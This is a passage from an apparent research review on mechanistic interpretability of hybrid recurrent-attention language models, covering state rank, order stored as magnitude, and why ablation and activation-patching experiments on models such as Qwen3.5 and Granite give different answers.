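When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random seeds, the numbers of registers and bundles stayed similar, but fewer than 1 percent of individual features reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The feature for list punctuation therefore belongs to one of many possible ways to divide up the state, and a researcher who trained a new autoencoder would probably have to label its features again. Steering also failed outside Qwen. In 3,600 trials with Mamba-2, writing the formula's direction into the state never made the target token more likely.

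### A few strong directions

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that the few directions that dominate a recurrent state have little to do with the content of the text, so reconstructing the state may be the wrong goal. In the three hybrids they profiled, the strongest direction accounted for 39 to 74 percent of the squared size of all queries, keys or values when the input was books. The share rose to between 72 and 90 percent with random tokens, which have no meaning to store. The directions also stayed nearly the same over 64,000 tokens.

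An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error reduces it most by reconstructing the largest components accurately. WriteSAE first subtracts the average state, which removes anything constant but leaves directions that are always present and vary in strength. A low reconstruction error could therefore mean that the features describe these directions well and the content poorly. This would fit the result in Qwen3.5-4B, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

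Researchers often describe this concentration by calling the state low-rank, but their definitions differ. For example, a state might have singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) of 10, 1, 1 and 1.

| Definition of effective rank | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| singular values above 0.0001 of the largest | Sun and colleagues | 4 |
| directions needed for 99 percent of the squared size | Jiang and colleagues | 3 |
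| total squared size divided by the largest squared value | Nazari and Rusch | 1.03 |

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) shows why an uneven state is hard to read accurately. In its example, a query along one of the weak directions returns a vector of length 1. If the query is off by a tenth of its length towards the strong direction, the error in the output is as large as the signal. A weak direction can still hold a fact, but only a very precise query will retrieve it.

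They also found that removing about half of the key and query channels, and with them half of the state, often caused only a modest loss in language modelling. Qwen3.5-9B still retrieved items from long texts afterwards, which they think may be due to its attention layers. The discarded half of the state may therefore have been empty, or it may have held information that attention could supply another way.

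Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, studied Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba hybrid. About half of its recurrent heads had states with very low rank, while the rank of the other heads' states grew towards the maximum of 128. Each head stayed in the same group throughout a text, and across prose, code and mathematics. Removing the low-rank heads reduced accuracy at finding a planted fact from 93.8 to 46.9 percent, while removing the high-rank heads reduced it only to 90.6 percent.

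Sun and colleagues suggest that the high-rank heads store every token and fill up with noise, while the low-rank heads select what to keep. They didn't test this directly. The contrast is also weaker in the version of the model trained for long reasoning, where accuracy fell from 90.6 to 62.5 percent without the high-rank heads and to 43.8 percent without the low-rank ones. All their reported scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had 32 questions. The drop from 93.8 to 90.6 percent would then be a difference of one question.

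If the low-rank heads do hold most of what retrieval needs, they would be a natural place to look for readable features, though low rank alone doesn't make a state easy to read. *SPARE* (2026), a method for compressing recurrent states, cautions that the directions carrying information may not line up with the model's channels and may change over time. A feature with a fixed direction could then describe a state well in one part of a text and badly in another.

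### Storing order as magnitude

All these methods assume that each piece of information has its own direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs, an older type of recurrent network whose state is a vector, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order.

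The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and stored the symbol's position as the magnitude along it. If $e_b$ and $e_d$ are the directions for the symbols b and d, the sequence "b, d" might leave the state $e_b+0.1e_d$, and "d, b" would leave $e_d+0.1e_b$. No direction represents "d in second place". To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, receives it back as its next input, removes it from the state and continues with the next largest. An autoencoder with one feature for b and one for d would activate the same two features for both sequences, and only their relative strengths would show the order.

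Csordás and colleagues tested this by changing one symbol in the stored sequence. In a network with a 64-number state, replacing a separate set of directions for each position never produced the right output, and doing the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 1 percent of the time. Subtracting the old symbol's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled for the position, worked 87 percent of the time. Probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed, even non-linear ones. A probe that removed each symbol before reading the next was right 98 percent of the time.

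The network may use the magnitude code because its state is small. A separate direction for each of thirty symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, far more than a state of 64 numbers can keep apart, while the magnitude code needs only 30. In a network with a state of 1,024 numbers, replacing the directions for each position worked every time. The scaled replacement also worked in 94 percent of cases, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses the code on which the edit is based.

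Csordás and colleagues suspect that state space models could learn codes that record order as magnitude, but did not test any. Decay would make such codes easy to learn. If a Mamba-2 layer with $a=0.5$ writes three values in a row under the same key of length 1, a matching query returns $v_3+0.5v_2+0.25v_1$, so each value's magnitude reflects its position. Later layers would still have to separate the three values. A current recurrent layer has a much larger state than a small GRU, but it also has to store far more than nine symbols. Repeating the experiment with a small Mamba-2 model at several state sizes would show whether it uses separate directions when it has room.

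## Why can removing a component and swapping it give different answers?

Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, while swapping in its output from another prompt tests whether that output can determine the answer. The two tests often disagree in hybrids because a model can have a second route to the answer that is too weak to override the route through the component, but strong enough to replace it when the component is removed.

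### The Address block in Qwen3.5-9B

The Address block of Qwen3.5-9B consists of the three recurrent layers just before the reader at layer 19. Transplanting the block's output from another prompt makes the model answer that prompt's question almost every time. But when Zeng, Feng and Chen set the output of the block's token mixers to zero in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, the model still answered all 100 dictionary prompts correctly, even though the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

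The damage showed up in a finer measure, the logit gap, which is the right value's score minus an alternative's. Zeng and colleagues averaged the gap over two versions of each prompt, one with the two values exchanged, to cancel out any general preference for one word. The gap fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Accuracy didn't change because it only measures whether the right value ranks first, and a gap of 11.6 still makes that value about 100,000 times as likely as the alternative.

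Attention layers 23 and 27 recover the answer. According to Zeng and colleagues, the recurrent blocks after the Address block also carry a weaker signal about which entry the question names. A made-up example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose the prompt asks about "ginger", the Address block adds 6 to the score of whichever entry it points to, and the later blocks together add 2.

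| Intervention | Score for ginger | Score for banana | Entry chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0 | ginger |
| remove the Address block | 2 | 0 | ginger |
| transplant the Address block from a "banana" prompt | 2 | 6 | banana |
| transplant the later blocks from a "banana" prompt | 6 | 2 | ginger |

The last row shows that transplants can also fail to reveal what a component can do. The later blocks could find the entry by themselves, but transplanting them changes nothing as long as the stronger signal is present.

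The model's first recurrent block, Encode, shows the opposite pattern. The model fails without it, but transplanting its output at the final position never changes the answer. The last token is the same in both prompts, so a block that mainly passes on each token's identity produces almost the same output there for both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out more generally, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that a transplant can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts.

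### Backups in transformers

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with two kinds of circuit. In an AND circuit, the output needs both components, so breaking either one ruins the answer, but if both are broken, restoring only one doesn't help. In an OR circuit, either component is enough, so breaking one has no effect, but if both are broken, restoring one brings the answer back. A researcher who only breaks components one at a time will therefore miss both components of an OR circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two procedures to recover complete circuits.

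Swapping a component between two ordinary prompts removes support for the old answer and adds support for a new one, so it can change the answer even when removing the component shows no effect.

Researchers had already found backups in transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer led another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model sizes and families, though it was incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) studied one transformer circuit for choosing the right name and found that its OR circuits usually joined functions in nearby layers. The readers in Qwen3.5-9B are also close together, separated by three recurrent layers.

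### What this means for attention maps

After the removal, two later layers did the lookup instead of layer 19. Layer 19's map is accurate about that layer, but someone who looked only at that map would conclude that the model had failed to find the entry.

The reverse error occurs in Granite-7B, which has two readers, at layers 25 and 35. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the first reader's Address block, layer 25 put 0.80 of its attention on the other prompt's entry, but the answer changed in only 3 to 6 percent of cases, depending on the prompt format. Layer 35 was still reading with the original query. Transplanting both blocks changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases.

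So a map can miss the right entry even when the model answers correctly, or clearly highlight an entry that the model doesn't use. To interpret one reader's map, researchers also have to check the later readers.

### Six sizes of Qwen3.5

Zeng and colleagues ran both tests on six Qwen3.5 models, each with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. In models with several Address blocks, they removed or transplanted all the blocks together.

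| Model | Address blocks | Attention layers they guide | Accuracy after removal (%) | Answers redirected by transplant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 of 6 | 15, 19, 23 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 of 6 | 15, 19, 23 | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 of 8 | 19, 23, 27 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 8 | 19, 23, 27 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 16 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 of 10 | 27, 31, 35 | 34 | 75 |

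The table gives 92 percent for Qwen3.5-9B after removal, while the 100 percent reported above is for the basic prompt format only. Accuracy was also 100 percent when the dictionary was a bulleted list, but it was 76 percent when each entry stated the value first, so the three formats average 92 percent. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the three figures are 13, 3 and 1 percent, which average to about 6. The paper doesn't say that its six-model comparison averages the formats, but these averages match the table.

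The 27-billion-parameter model is the extreme case. Its five Address blocks contain 15 of its 48 recurrent layers, and it made no errors with all five removed. Transplanting all five redirected 98 percent of its answers, though no single block could do so. A researcher who removed these blocks and measured only accuracy would have no reason to suspect that they normally choose the entry.

In the models with up to 9 billion parameters, the first reader influences the later ones, so one Address block can guide all three readers. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers. For example, in the 27-billion-parameter model, transplanting the first three Address blocks moves the attention of layers 39 and 43, but the attention of layers 51 and 59 moves only when the other two blocks are transplanted as well.

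Larger models in the table seem to need their Address blocks less, except for the largest, whose accuracy drops to 34 percent. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so in this respect it is closer to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models. With only one such model in the comparison, we can't tell whether this explains the drop. Zeng and colleagues leave the question to future work.

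### One layer or a whole block

The size of the component matters as much as the type of test. Zeng and colleagues compared each Address block with its individual layers, using the basic prompt format.

| Model | Transplant whole block: answers redirected (%) | Best single layer (%) | Remove whole block: accuracy (%) | Most damaging single layer: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99 | 0 | 13 | 90 |
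| Qwen3.5-9B | 99 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Granite-1B | 100 | 93 | 0 | 73 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, searching the block one layer at a time would find almost nothing by either method, as expected if each of the three layers supplied part of the signal. If each added 2 to the requested entry in the example above, transplanting one would give "banana" 2 points and leave "ginger" with 6. The reader's attention is a more sensitive measure than its answers. Transplanting the best single layer raised attention to the other prompt's entry from at most 0.01 to 0.10, which was not enough to change any answer.

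In Granite-1B, single layers do have large effects, but which layer has the largest effect depends on the test, even within one block. Swapping layer 23 redirects the most answers, while removing layer 24 does the most damage.

### Removing every layer of one kind

A cruder approach is to remove all the attention, or all the recurrence, and see which removal reduces performance more. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó did this in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (first version March 2026). They tested the sequential hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B and the parallel hybrid Falcon-H1-0.5B on five benchmarks and measured perplexity on encyclopaedia text. The table includes two of the benchmarks, the MMLU exam and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both.

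| Model | Removed | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | nothing | 48.9 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| | 18 recurrent layers | 25.0 | 26.8 | 268,337 |
| | 6 attention layers | 21.4 | 34.1 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | nothing | 56.8 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| | all recurrent branches | 22.4 | 26.5 | 295 |
| | all attention branches | 22.8 | 36.9 | 17.7 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that both models use both their recurrent and attention parts, and that the recurrent part is the dominant contributor to next-token prediction, as measured by these removals. They don't call it the primary component in general, because attention matters just as much for most of the benchmarks.

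The paper's control experiments weaken the evidence from Qwen. Removing 18 random layers lowered the average benchmark score to 19.9 percent, about the same as removing the 18 recurrent layers (20.2), and raised perplexity even more, to an average of 1.7 million. The enormous perplexity after removing the recurrent layers may therefore mostly reflect how many layers were removed. Removing a layer in Qwen also skipped its feed-forward part, so the model lost more than its token mixers.

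Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five trials. One of those trials happened to include the model's first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is less damage than removing attention caused, so the overall average doesn't show that attention is unusually easy to do without.

The Falcon result is better evidence, because both removals affect 36 branches and leave the feed-forward parts in place. Perplexity still rose about 17 times as high without recurrence as without attention.

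Afendulev and colleagues raise a different objection to this kind of study: a standard benchmark requires the model to retrieve items and maintain the right kind of response at the same time, so a lower score can't be attributed to either function. On grade-school mathematics, all four removals left scores of 3 percent or less, which are little help in working out what each part does. Afendulev and colleagues therefore used narrow tasks to test the cache and the state. Perplexity has a similar problem because it averages over every kind of token. The objection undermines attempts to infer from the scores what each part is for, but not the finding that the models need both parts.

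Among single-layer removals in Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing attention layer 15 caused the largest average drop on MMLU and a set of science questions, followed by removing recurrent layer 0. Zeng and colleagues independently identified layer 15 as the first reader in this model, and found that it could not retrieve anything without layer 0. The benchmark scores correctly picked out both layers, but would not have been enough to show what either one does.

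### States the model never reaches by itself

Removing a component leaves the model in a state that ordinary text doesn't produce, and later layers may fail because they weren't trained on anything like it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and consider the average over many texts a slightly more principled replacement. But the average may also be a value the model never computes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that both replacements take the model too far from realistic activations.

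Kale and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement value matters by repeating their replacements in Nemotron-H-8B with zeros instead of averages. The loss of accuracy grew from 2.5 to 19.1 percentage points for the five recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and from 7.6 to 37.5 points for the five earlier layers. Most of the damage from zeroing thus came from the zeros themselves, not from losing information about the particular prompt.

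The removals in Qwen3.5 also used zeros, which tend to do extra damage. Qwen3.5-9B still answered correctly despite this, which is strong evidence that it can do without the Address block. The collapse of Qwen3.5-0.8B is weaker evidence that it needs the block, though its answers do follow the block in a transplant.

Transplants can also mislead, especially when they replace only part of an activation, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. Transplanting only the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from A into B turns $(0,0)$ into $(1,1)$. The second entry is now 1, so the output changes, and the diagonal direction seems to carry the information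 that distinguishes the prompts, even though the model never used that direction. Transplanting the whole activation gives $(2,0)$ and correctly has no effect.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that is inactive on all normal inputs and still produce the answer the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating the intervention in different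 contexts.

Kale and colleagues cite both papers as a reason to prefer matched transplants to removal in their main experiments. When they copy the whole residual stream at the final token, the diagonal problem can't arise, because they don't pick out a direction. The model did compute the copied vector, but the transplant combines it with keys, values and recurrent states from a different prompt, and that combination is new. The Address block transplants also create a new combination, because they leave a strong signal for "banana" beside weaker ones for "ginger", which no ordinary dictionary prompt would do.

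To check for such problems, Kale and colleagues also measured how far the altered runs strayed from normal ones. In one set of memory exchanges, extreme activations at the final layer were no more common than in unaltered runs. They say these checks don't prove that every inserted state is normal, and Grant and colleagues warn that even a smaller shift may activate a hidden pathway. The best protection may be to make precise predictions. The Address block transplants almost always made the model name the one value out of eight that belonged to the other prompt's key, which an intervention that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to do.

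### Differences in training

Comparisons between released models have another weakness, which better interventions can't fix. The models differ in training data and procedures as well as design. Kale and colleagues say their twelve models can show where a key becomes an answer, but not what makes the models differ.

The same caution applies to a comparison in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Removing six random layers raised perplexity by an average factor of about 5,400 in the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B and 640,000 in the transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B. Hybrids may tolerate missing layers better, as Borobia and colleagues suggest. But the transformer is from an older generation and has about a third fewer parameters, and the hybrid's average again depends heavily on whether a trial removed the first layer.

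Pretraining models on the same data while changing one design feature at a time would separate these causes. Developers have done this for the position of attention layers in small hybrids, and Borobia and colleagues describe a larger set of models from *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). The set contains 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, covering six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full attention. Recall reached a transformer's level at ratios between three to one and six to one.

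Applying both removal and transplants to a set like this could show whether backup routes depend on the number of attention layers or on the type of recurrence. Testing the apparent trend in Qwen3.5 would require models of several sizes trained on the same data, along with dense and mixture-of-experts versions of the same design. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

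Training a model from scratch without a component can also show whether it would learn another way to do that component's job, which no intervention on a finished model can show. Borobia and colleagues note that removing a component after training is different from training a model without it. Granite-1B retrieves nothing once it loses its Address block, but a model trained without those recurrent layers might learn to form the query in another way.
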